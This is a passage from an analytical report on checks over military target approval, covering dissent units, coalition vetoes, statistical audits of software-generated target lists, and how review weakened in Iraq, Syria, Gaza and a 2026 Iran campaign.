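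The Americans had also failed to foresee the 1973 war, and the CIA's director, William Colby, wanted something similar. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how the plan failed. "Everyone wants a challenge mechanism," Colby's staff noted, but they predicted a quarrel over the details. The managers they interviewed complained that deadlines were too short, and that a person assigned to play a role drifts towards extreme positions because everybody knows it is a role. One senior officer asked what policymakers should do with a second opinion that nobody had grounds to believe. The staff concluded that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any real effect. The same could happen with any red team designed by the people it will criticise.

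The Israeli unit survived, but its influence varied. *Intelligence Supervision*, published by INSS, a research institute at Tel Aviv University, reviews a history of the unit written with access to internal documents. The historians found that the unit was most effective when the head of military intelligence trusted its chief. They also note that the unit exists to unsettle other analysts, but if it unsettles them too much, they stop including it in the discussions it could influence. The historians would judge the unit by whether it makes analysts compete over how to interpret events, not by whether its predictions come true. This standard is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to recognise.

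By 2023 the unit had shrunk. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that the military had cut the unit's officers and lowered its commander's rank, and that the unit had lost its relevance. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States, put its staff at one civilian and a few reservists.

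The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit disputed the prevailing belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority was recovering. He made the same case in a speech on the 26th and to the head of military intelligence on the 27th, ten days before Hamas attacked.

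This is good evidence that an official critic can be right and still change nothing. The evidence is limited because the account comes from the officer's own letter, written two months after the attack, and the quoted passages contain no prediction of when or how Hamas would strike. A unit required to argue the opposite view will also sometimes be right by luck, and there seems to be no public record of its false warnings. Hanauer and Connell doubt that more staff would have helped, because senior officers were unwilling to be persuaded.

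Sincere objectors did no better. Conscripts watching cameras on the Gaza border reported men with maps examining the fence, at first once or twice a week and later every day. A senior commander threatened one conscript with a court martial if she went on about "nonsense". A signals intelligence sergeant known as "V" warned that Hamas was practising a plan for a mass invasion. A lieutenant colonel told her the plan sounded imaginary, and The Jerusalem Post reports that he never passed her warnings to the top of military intelligence. Hanauer and Connell blame a rigid hierarchy that was especially dismissive of women.

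Nemeth's participants all read the dissenter's arguments because the experimenter put them on the screen, but in Israel the officer who disagreed with the warning also controlled whether anyone else saw it. A dissent channel for targets would therefore have to send each objection automatically to somebody outside the objector's chain of command, who would reply in writing before the strike. Objectors should also express their doubts as numerical probabilities. Hanauer and Connell point out that the Israeli warnings ranged from bare reports to confident alarms, which made them easy to dismiss one by one, whereas American intelligence agencies tie words such as "very likely" to set percentages. If an analyst wrote "about a 40 per cent chance that this is a civilian office", the commander could weigh that estimate against the score of 91.

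The incentives to heed dissent are probably weaker when approving targets than when assessing warnings of attack. Israeli officers who ignored a warning put their own country at risk, and inquiries have examined them ever since. Staff who mistakenly strike a taxi office may never learn of the error.

### Vetoes in coalitions

A veto should be the strongest of the four designs, because its holder does not have to persuade anybody. But it can fail even when the holder has heard the doubts, as it did in the Dutch strike on the bomb factory at Hawija.

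Treffers (2020), in *Airwars learns that another Coalition ally had refused*, draws on the Dutch defence ministry's investigation, finished in 2016. Planners concluded from earlier attacks on similar targets that the damage might exceed the official collateral damage estimate, but they expected it to stay inside the industrial complex and, at night, to harm only property. The Dutch red card holder knew this, judged the expected damage not excessive, and let the strike go ahead. His concern about the damage was justified, but he had no independent way to check the planners' expectation that it would be contained.

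A senior officer from another country told Airwars that at least one other ally had already refused the strike, apparently because of the risk to civilians. If that is true, an ally rightly objected and had the power to refuse, but its refusal only led another country to drop the bombs. The claim rests on one unnamed official, and Treffers does not say whether the Dutch knew about the refusal.

Suppose a coalition offers a bad target to three allies in turn, and each has an even chance of refusing it. All three will refuse only one time in eight, and with five allies, all will refuse only one time in 32. Adding allies who can refuse therefore makes it more likely that one accepts, unless each refusal and its reasons stay in the target folder for the next officer to read. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) reports that the Dutch ministry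 now wants letters of intent with its regular partners to settle, before a coalition begins, how they will limit and report civilian harm. Those letters could also require partners to disclose earlier refusals.

The holder of a veto also needs some distance from the mission. NL Times reports that the Dutch red card holder was the commander of the detachment, who also ran the missions, although the defence ministry had given parliament the impression that the holder was in Qatar. The officers who assisted him in Qatar were probably of lower rank, which made it harder to get sensitive information from allies. After the Hawija strike, the commander also filled in the report, and he ticked "no" when asked whether he suspected civilian harm, because he had seen no "hard evidence". In 2018 the ministry separated the red card role from command of the detachment.

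The defence minister of the time also told parliament that the pilot could have aborted the mission if worried about the risks, but the commission of inquiry found that the pilot had no say in the matter, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). According to Just Security, the ministry has since promised to tell parliament at the start of each new operation how good its own intelligence is. This would let members judge how much weight to give a Dutch refusal or approval.

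### Auditing a machine-made list

Software makes it much easier to measure how often nominations are wrong. A human analyst's folders differ from one another, but one program can produce thousands of nominations by the same method, so a team can investigate a random sample thoroughly and count the mistakes. The historians of the Israeli unit worry that a small team of critics cannot keep up with the volume of data or with growing trust in automation. Random sampling mostly solves the volume problem, because the sample size needed for a long list depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the list's length.

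Suppose a share *p* of the entries is wrong. The chance that a random entry is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* entries in a sample are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. So the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 10 per cent of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 22 has about a 90 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^22) of including at least one wrong entry. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 230.

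| Share of entries that are wrong | Sample for a 90% chance of finding an error | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

These figures assume a long list. On a list of 100 with 10 wrong entries, checking 20 is enough, because each correct entry the team checks makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to be wrong. On a list of 100 with a single wrong entry, the team would have to check 90.

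They also assume that the auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, the software appears to be wrong half as often, and the sample needed for a 10 per cent error rate rises from 22 to 45. An audit, like corroboration, therefore needs evidence that the software has not used.

A small sample with no errors is weak evidence that the list is accurate. A team that checks 22 entries and finds no errors can rule out, with 90 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 10 per cent. If it finds two errors, the estimated rate is 9 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 29 per cent. A commander would need hundreds of thorough investigations to tell whether the software is wrong one time in 100 or one time in 20.

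The sample must be random for any of this to hold. A red team that picks suspicious-looking entries will probably find more errors, but the result is weak evidence about the rest of the list. The team can do a targeted search after the random sample. If the sample turns up a taxi office, the team can search the whole list for other buildings that the software nominated because of their antennas, radio traffic and cars outside, since the same fault may have produced dozens of them.

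### A threshold that halts the list

If software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, an audit of 38 would find about four errors. If staff deleted only those four, the force would still strike 96 wrong targets. The audit would give the commander an estimate of the error rate, but the commander may accept it. Lavender reportedly stayed in use with a known error rate of about 10 per cent.

Auditing a sample protects people on the rest of the list only if strikes stop when the audit finds a set number of errors. For example, if the sample contains two errors, a rule could bar attacks on every target on the list until reviewers have checked each target, or until technicians have corrected the fault and a fresh list has passed the audit. A lower threshold would catch more bad lists but also halt more good ones.

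| Rule | Chance of halting a list that is 10% wrong | Chance of halting a list that is 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check 22, halt at one error | 90% | 20% |
| Check 22, halt at two errors | 66% | 2% |
| Check 38, halt at two errors | 90% | 6% |

The third rule catches as many bad lists as the first and halts far fewer good ones, but it requires 16 more investigations. At two hours each, 38 investigations take 76 hours, or roughly one shift for ten analysts. Reviewing all 1,000 targets for twenty minutes each would take 333 hours.

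Somebody has to set the threshold for the number of errors before the audit starts, so that staff can't explain errors away one at a time. On the night before the Hamas attack, at least five warning signs reached Israeli military intelligence and the command responsible for Gaza, including a burst of newly activated phone cards and the movement of Hamas's military chief into a bunker. Ynet's *October 7*, reporting newly declassified findings in 2026, describes how officials found an explanation for each sign instead of considering them together. Staff could treat audit errors the same way, explaining that a taxi office was listed because of its unusual antennas, that another entry relied on an old address, and that a third came from a faulty sensor. Even if each explanation were true, the list would still be 10 per cent wrong.

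The rule also has to forbid repeat samples. Under the third rule, a list that is 10 per cent wrong passes about 10 per cent of the time. If a commander can order a new sample after each failure, the list's chance of passing rises to about 18 per cent with two attempts and 26 per cent with three.

Halting a list takes targets away from the commander, so someone else should decide whether the halt applies. An American commander may strike a target even after the intelligence agencies have voted against it, and if commanders could also override an audit, its findings would be only advisory. An officer outside the operation could decide whether to resume, with each decision to resume reported to the inspector general. The halt could reasonably exempt targets that staff had identified without the software, such as a bunker known for years.

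Passing an audit cannot replace checking each target, because the duty to verify applies to every attack. A list that is 99 per cent right still contains ten wrong targets in every thousand. No calculation determines which error rate is low enough to tolerate, and no army has published the rate it would accept.

In dynamic targeting there is no finished list to sample, because nominations arrive one at a time and some disappear within the hour. Staff could instead audit the previous day's nominations, including those already struck, and apply any halt to the software's output from then on. This would not prevent the first mistaken strike on a site such as the taxi office, but it could prevent later ones.

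## What happened to the checks in Iraq, Syria and Gaza

An audit that halts a target list is still only a proposal, but armies do have other checks on approval. These weakened in two recent air campaigns when commanders wanted more strikes. An American-led coalition bombed Islamic State in Iraq and Syria from 2014 until the group lost its last territory in 2019, and Israel began bombing Gaza in October 2023. In one or both campaigns, senior officers let lower-ranking people approve strikes, troops classed strikes as self-defence to avoid a longer procedure, commanders accepted more civilian deaths, and staff shortened or skipped checks.

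Analysts and soldiers found most of the targets in Iraq and Syria without nomination software. The campaign is still relevant because most of the checks that failed come after nomination, and because much of the pressure on them came from the number of targets, which software increases. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan 2021), a New York Times investigation, quotes Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser who studied the campaign's civilian casualties. Lewis said that commanders could have used precision weapons to lower the risk to civilians, but used them to attack city streets that they would once have had to leave alone. Commanders could likewise use the time saved by nomination software to attack more targets instead of checking each one more carefully.

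### Approval passes to junior commanders

Most American strikes in this campaign went through strike cells like the one that later ran the Kabul attack. On paper, each cell included drone crews, intelligence analysts, lawyers and specialists in limiting civilian casualties, and a senior officer either approved a strike or authorised a subordinate commander to do so. Khan reports that ground commanders gained more authority to call in strikes as the fighting intensified.

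The most disputed case is Talon Anvil, a secret special operations cell that carried out a significant part of the air war in Syria. The Times reported in December 2021 that relatively low-ranking Delta Force commandos, usually sergeants, ordered most of its strikes. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who once directed strikes, defends the cells in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He writes that enlisted soldiers never had final approval and that a senior commander oversaw every cell. He adds that delegation exists to get help to ground forces when seconds matter.

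These accounts are more similar than they seem. If an officer approves a whole class of strikes in advance, the sergeant who picks the target in effect makes the last decision, even though the officer remains responsible. Senator Schiff's bill would allow the same arrangement, because it would let one commander answer for a "class of engagements".

Bryant also cites a 2018 Pentagon review, which found that delegation "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties". This does not rule out indirect effects, such as a junior commander having fewer analysts to consult. Lewis, who worked on what appears to be the same review, told the Times that the final report left out almost all of his findings. The review is therefore weak evidence that delegation was harmless, but nobody has published figures showing that it caused harm.

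### Strikes classed as self-defence

American rules of engagement also offered a faster route to a strike, through self-defense. Troops may defend themselves against an attack (a "hostile act") or an imminent threat of one ("hostile intent"), and commanders can extend that protection to allied forces. Planned strikes often need approvals that, according to Bryant, can take hours, days or even weeks.

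According to the Times, Talon Anvil claimed self-defence for nearly every strike, even when the target was miles from any fighting. Stars and Stripes (2021), summarising the Times report, adds that some pilots refused to bomb questionable targets, senior CIA officials complained, and Air Force intelligence analysts sometimes argued with the cell. Most of this comes from unnamed sources, and Bryant dismisses it as a handful of unvetted anecdotes.

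He argues that distance from the front does not matter. His examples of legitimate self-defence are gun trucks closing in on friendly troops, an artillery piece within range of them, and a known enemy commander coordinating further attacks. The first two are easy to accept, but the third would cover most commanders in any war. It would also cover the supposed command post, because a brigade staff coordinates attacks. An operator who believed the software's score of 91 could class a strike on the building as self-defence and so avoid the vetting that might have found the taxi firm.

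Bryant says a car driving along a road would become a target only if vetted intelligence, intercepts or live reconnaissance tied its occupants to hostile intent. That is a reasonable standard, but the faster route leaves others less time to check that the intelligence meets it.

Advocates of fixed minimum checks worry that an exception for urgent cases will grow until it covers most nominations. If the Times's account is right, that happened at Talon Anvil. A simple log might have exposed it early by showing an inspector that nearly every strike was labelled self-defence, and how far each target was from friendly troops.

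Lewis told the Times that the civilian casualty rate in Syria rose significantly every year the cell operated and was ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. This fits the claim that the cell avoided checks, but fighting in Syria's crowded cities could explain part of the difference, and the comparison does not separate self-defence strikes from the rest.

### What the Pentagon's files show

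The Times sued for the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria and obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866. They cover strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning its strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties.

The files contain many examples of shortened checks. Sometimes crews had recorded only seconds of video before a strike. In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians entered the target area after the crew released the weapon. Khan thinks a wider camera view or more drones could have prevented many of these deaths, but the pace of the fighting was intense and surveillance aircraft were scarce.

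In other cases, staff carried out the check and the strike still killed civilians. On 13 January 2017, a ground controller and an aircrew discussed a building in East Mosul by typed chat. The crew had to report how many men, women and children they had seen, and somebody typed in the count, which the Pentagon blacked out before releasing the record. The controller cleared the attack. The aircraft hit the building, fired at men running nearby, and later hit the building again. Nobody typed that there seemed to be children as well until towards the end, as men got into a van. Three families had been inside the building, and eight civilians died. The record shows that the crew reported a count, but not whether they had noticed the families.

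Haste explains only some of the failures. Khan found that strikes planned well in advance also frequently killed civilians, as happened at Hawija after about six months of work on the target. The files cover only strikes that led to a report of civilian harm, so they cannot show how often the checks worked.

Reviews after the strikes gave commanders little reason to restore a check that staff had skipped. In many cases, the command that approved a strike also reviewed it. Military officials interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. The files contain no finding of wrongdoing and record one possible violation of the rules of engagement, which concerned the procedure for identifying a target.

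Captain Bill Urban, the spokesman for Central Command, told the Times that the military investigates every credible case and tries to learn from its mistakes. He said that staff facing credible threats have little time, and that an honest mistake based on the best available information is not in itself a reason for discipline. That standard is fair to the individual officer, but a command that closes each case as an honest mistake may never notice that many of them share a cause. Military officials admitted to the Times that they had not analysed the assessments together.

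### Raqqa, where staff followed the procedure

In 2017, coalition aircraft helped Kurdish-led forces take the Syrian city of Raqqa from Islamic State. The Pentagon later asked the research organisation RAND to study the battle. RAND interviewed more than 80 people and examined strike logs and casualty assessments, according to *Civilian Casualties*, published by the Syrian activist group Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently.

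RAND found that the Pentagon had followed its own policies, which go further than the law of war requires, and did not accuse anyone of breaking that law. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports that RAND attributed the civilian casualties mainly to conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence. Amnesty International and Airwars estimated that 1,600 civilians had died, and verified 641 of the deaths.

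An officer reviewing one building could not change decisions made long before that had made the battle more dangerous for civilians. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn't do enough to lessen civilian casualties*, RAND concluded that surrounding the city had probably increased the harm to civilians. It also found that relying on air power, with few American troops on the ground, had reduced the risk to those troops and raised it for civilians.

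*Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as 'Cautionary Tale'* (2022) describes an airstrike that destroyed a five-storey residential block where families were sheltering in the basement, killing at least 32 people, 20 of them children. A longer review might not have helped, because watching more video from above would not have shown who was in the basement. Raqqa is therefore stronger evidence for the critics' view that approval comes too late than for a minimum review time, although a rule requiring evidence of who was indoors might have stopped some strikes.

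The Pentagon did not dispute that its procedures needed work. Baldor reported that its press secretary, John Kirby, said no other military works as hard to reduce civilian harm, but that the American military still causes it. Kirby promised to use RAND's recommendations in the civilian harm plan that Austin issued later that year.

### Gaza: the stated procedure and the reported practice

In a statement published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describe a standing procedure that binds all their intelligence officers. Under this procedure, software may suggest where to look, but a trained analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike after considering legal and humanitarian questions. Neither Lavender nor the Gospel, which the military calls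 Habsora, may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

Two investigations give a different picture. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), published with the Hebrew site Local Call, is based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) is based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them also anonymous. More than 25 of those interviewed had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

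| Step | Stated procedure | Reported practice | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining a suggestion | An analyst independently examines its basis and validity | For suspected junior militants, a check that the person was male | Several unnamed officers, in +972 Magazine |
| Relying on the software | Never the sole basis for a target | In some units, a listing in Lavender was enough | Three unnamed officers, in Kingsley |
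| Keeping data current | Staff regularly update and verify Lavender | Databases sometimes held outdated information | Six unnamed officers, in Kingsley |
| Estimating civilian deaths | A separate assessment for each strike, using all reasonably available information | Routine use of phone activity in the wider neighbourhood | 17 unnamed soldiers and officials, in Kingsley |

The stated procedure is weaker than the word "independently" suggests. An analyst examines a suggestion from the Gospel in light of the sources it is based on, and adds other sources only where relevant. The examination can therefore rest entirely on the software's data, which makes it what Wolf calls a plausibility test. The published description also sets no minimum time for it.

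### How the check on Lavender shrank

According to +972's sources, Lavender began the war as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks in, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked as militants and found that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved its sweeping use. A senior officer called "B." said that he and others did more checks at first, but came to rely on the system and in the end only confirmed that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day.

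The sample was a reasonable size. If it contained 300 people and 30 were misidentified, the true error rate was probably between about 7 and 14 per cent. But commanders treated an error rate of about one in ten as a reason to stop checking individuals rather than to halt the list, even though those checks were the only way to find the people who had been misidentified.

The 10 per cent figure may also have understated the errors that followed. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the score at which Lavender's suspects became targets, and the system then picked out police and civil defence workers. People with lower scores are less likely to be militants, so a sample taken at the higher threshold is a poor guide to the error rate among them. B. also said that most mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The sample tested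 whether a person belonged to Hamas. If it did not also test who was holding the phone, those errors were in addition to the 10 per cent.

Pressure to find more targets helps explain the change. Officers had exhausted much of the prewar list of vetted targets within days, and five told the Times that superiors encouraged many officers to propose a certain number each day. B. described people shouting for more. He also said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A grieving analyst may judge badly, which is a serious point in favour of the software, but that does not justify leaving the software's errors unchecked.

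Another officer said that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, so it made sense to investigate only senior commanders. The size of the task makes this less convincing. At its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people. Reviewing each for twenty minutes would take about 12,300 hours, or roughly 15 eight-hour shifts for 100 analysts. The Times reports that hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets. They also had other work, though, and twenty minutes might not have been enough. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) similarly argues that with enough analysts to study every recommendation, the two systems could have been a useful starting point, like a specialised search engine.

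The time went instead to elite units searching for senior leaders and top commanders. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid missing a valuable target. An army trying to protect civilians would spend the time on low-ranking recruits, because intelligence staff are far less likely to mistake someone else for a brigade commander they have tracked for years than for one of thousands of little-known recruits.

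### How far the accounts can be trusted

The 20-second figure comes from one unnamed officer describing his own work. At least eight officers told The Times that the amount of verification differed from unit to unit, and some said they confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. The Times also describes Lavender as a database of suspects' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the military's description than to +972's account of a program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100.

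The dates in the +972 account are also hard to reconcile. It says sweeping use of Lavender was approved about two weeks into the war, but one of the officers it quotes, "E.", said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Another officer described the list growing a few weeks later, as Israeli brigades entered Gaza. The officers may have served in different units or misremembered the dates, but it is unclear how long the 20-second check was in use.

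The Israeli military denies the +972 account. It told the Times that officers always verified what the automated systems produced, that treating a listing in Lavender as confirmation was never policy, and that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on it alone. An unnamed Israeli intelligence official told the Washington Post that an officer must sign off on each recommendation, as NZ Herald reports. Some units could still have breached the procedure, even if doing so was never policy, and the existence of the procedure is not evidence that superiors noticed.

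RUSI, a British defence institute, acknowledges in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot be certain without access to the systems, but it thinks the evidence suggests that the Israeli military put speed before accuracy. David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, also urged caution in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), saying that if things are going wrong, it is because people have set the wrong rules, not because the machines are malfunctioning. The officers' accounts mostly support him, since they describe people choosing the threshold, accepting the error rate and dropping the checks. A log of each review would show which units followed the procedure.

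### A higher limit on civilian deaths

The evidence on casualty limits is much firmer. The Times checked the military orders with officers who knew their content, and the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

| Date | Rule for strikes in Gaza |
|---|---|
| Before the war | Officers often had to conclude that no civilians would be hurt. Sometimes they could risk up to five deaths, and rarely ten or more |
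| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, even to kill the lowest-ranking fighters |
| 8 October | Strikes may together endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | The daily limit ends |
| 5 November | Officers need special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when striking low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Officers need special permission for nearly all strikes that endanger more than 10, except against the most senior Hamas commanders |

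The order of 7 October delegated approval and raised the limit on expected civilian deaths, so a mid-ranking officer could approve strikes that would previously have been exceptional. American practice in the war against Islamic State was stricter on this point. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander there, said in 2021 that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command, and that the limit for a low-level enemy commander was typically zero.

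Israel's stated procedure requires officers to weigh each strike separately and forbids approving strikes by category. A limit of 20 can be consistent with that rule, because an officer could still refuse a strike expected to kill three people. But according to +972's sources, officers applied the limit to all suspected junior militants without weighing each case. Dorsey sees this danger in numerical limits, that officers come to treat a maximum as an allowance. Schmitt told the Times that mid-ranking officers might read even the daily limit of 500 as a quota.

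The daily limit came closer than any other check in either campaign to the cap on total volume that critics of approval checks should want. Military officials described it as a precaution to restrain the number of strikes. If every strike had used the full allowance of 20, the limit would have allowed 25 strikes a day. It lasted two days, and then officers could approve as many strikes as they believed were lawful.

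The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, shows how the two standards differed. When Israel targeted his home in 2014, the military phoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. By 10 October 2023 such warnings were optional, and an airstrike that day killed him and 20 members of his family, according to his brother. Commanders who saw Hamas's attack as an existential threat, as a senior Israeli officer described it, were no longer willing to let a target escape in order to spare his family.

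### Estimates that went out of date

For many strikes, officers estimated the number of civilians in a building from phone activity in the surrounding area. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone and wi-fi use in each with prewar levels, and usually assumed that a building's residents had left at the same rate as their neighbours. Officers sometimes checked more carefully by hacking a target's phone to hear who was with him, or by trying to trace the phones of the building's known residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said they often lacked the time or resources for these checks, especially for low-ranking targets.

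The assumption failed in the Zeitoun district on 16 November 2023, when an airstrike aimed at a tunnel hit the Malaka family's house. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. Two surviving brothers told the Times that relatives had moved in, that 52 people were inside, and that at least 42 died. Most of the neighbourhood had left, so the phone estimate would have been only a handful of people. Phone service had also failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so even tracing the residents' phones might have made the house look empty.

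There were so many strikes that estimates were often old by the time of the attack, and eight officers described gaps of several hours. In mid-November, a strike meant to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad came seven hours after the last check on him. He had left, and the strike killed two women, according to two people familiar with the case. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

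Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues throughout November and December to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians, but little or nothing changed for at least several weeks, according to internal assessments seen by the Times. Senior American special operations officers also warned their Israeli counterparts repeatedly that the model's figures were dangerously inaccurate. These were sincere objections from people who knew the subject, but nobody had to answer them before the next strike. Eleven officers said that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilians killed, so the army could hardly test whether the model was right.

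### Limits that held or came back

Requiring senior approval did not always restrain strikes. Strikes expected to endanger more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or sometimes political leaders, and officers apparently followed that rule. The leaders approved several, including one in October 2023 that killed the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari and, by Airwars' estimate, at least 125 other people. Strikes near schools and health facilities also needed senior approval, which commanders regularly gave.

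On paper, the tighter casualty limits of November and January had more effect than the referral rules, but mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes expected to endanger up to ten civilians, well above the prewar norm. Israel tightened the rules amid international criticism and, according to +972's sources, American pressure. Most homes in Gaza were also damaged or destroyed by then, so linking suspects to addresses no longer worked well. E. thought the attacks on junior militants stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The average number of munitions Israel used each month fell from nearly 15,000 in October and November 2023 to under 2,500 between February and May 2024, but the rules alone cannot explain this fall.

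B.'s account is the clearest sign that a numerical limit can restrict attacks. He said that after the first week the limit for suspected junior militants dropped from 15 civilians to five, which made attacks "really difficult" because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. Superiors then raised the limit again. The Times does not report the drop, so it rests on his word. If he is right, staff obeyed the limit, but its protection lasted only until their superiors changed it.

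## What happened to the checks in the 2026 Iran campaign

American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. According to an Airwars investigation cited by The Intercept (2026), they hit far more sites in the first days than either country had in any recent campaign. Airwars does not appear to have published a count for the whole campaign, so the figures for its pace come from American officials.

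| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 | General Dan Caine |
| 96 hours | 2,000 | 500 | Cameron Stanley, under oath |
| First 30 days | More than 11,000 | 370 | General Dan Caine |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | 340 | Cameron Stanley |

*'Just Beginning'* (2026) reports the one-day figure from a Pentagon briefing, and the 30-day figure comes from the U.S. Army's *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury*. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the 38-day figure at a technology event, according to Breaking Defense, and swore to the 96-hour figure in a statement to a federal court in Mississippi, according to Common Dreams. The government filed the statement to support its side of a case, and Stanley used it to praise AI's efficiency, so it is not a neutral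 audit. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* interprets him as crediting Maven, which Palantir makes, while Common Dreams interprets him as crediting a version of the Grok model that runs inside Maven.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, puts the first day's total at ten times what was possible before Maven. More than 2,000 of the 13,000 targets were command-and-control targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The supposed command post in the invented case would be one of these. These figures measure output, not how many people reviewed each target or for how long.

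Caine's point about months or years of planning partly answers this. But a target can stay on file for years without anyone looking at it again, and this seems to have happened with a school in the southern town of Minab.

### The strike on the school

According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 a.m. on Saturday 28 February, the start of the Iranian working week. At least six hit a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and a seventh appears to have hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school next to it. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three and estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

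Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. It puts the total between 157 and 168. The Airwars figure is firmer than the state media figure because outsiders can check the names.

The missiles hit the building planners had chosen, but American records described it wrongly. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate school entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

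The mistake in the invented taxi office case is hard to catch because the office resembles a command post. The Minab school looked like a school, and a reviewer with a recent photograph could probably have seen that within a minute or two. The evidence the reviewer looked at would have mattered much more than the length of the review.

Most of what is public about the approval comes from unnamed people. The Los Angeles Times account is a Bloomberg investigation that draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry and more than two dozen other people. The other main account is a CNN report of 7 July. Straight Arrow News and Aydogan (2026) summarise that report, so a corroboration rule would count all three as one source. Some of CNN's sources may also have spoken to Bloomberg. People close to an inquiry can have reasons to steer the blame towards a contractor, a commander or a cabinet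 secretary, but the satellite images don't depend on what these people said.

### The checks one by one

In the table, "absent" means nobody carried out the check. "Bypassed" means somebody went ahead despite its warning, and "blind" means the check took place but could not show staff the school.

| Check | State at Minab | Proposed safeguard that would have acted there |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst's note about changes to the site | Present but blind: the note was in an unconnected system | Dissent channel, if it kept notes with the site's record |
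| New imagery for an old record | Apparently absent | Independent corroboration |
| Warnings that records were out of date | Present but bypassed | Independent corroboration that no commander can waive |
| Preparation of the target list | Present but blind: the site kept its old classification | Red team that checks a random sample |
| Flags for stale data in Maven | Apparently absent, though some staff relied on them | Independent corroboration, with a date on each item |
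| Review by the civilian harm team | Absent | Red team |
| Check for civilians before launch | Unknown | Last look |

A minimum review time and a caseload cap could have made several of these checks easier, but neither would have given the reviewer a new photograph.

### The note and the missing photograph

An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The people who later built the target list therefore worked from a record that still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

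The usual kind of dissent channel might not have helped, because it lets people object to a nomination, and in 2019 the analyst may have had none to object to. The analyst's note needed to stay with the site until someone proposed attacking it. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the database of potential targets and gives each one an identifier, so staff could have filed every note about a site under that identifier, whichever tool the analyst was using. Anyone who opened the record in February 2026 would then have seen the note.

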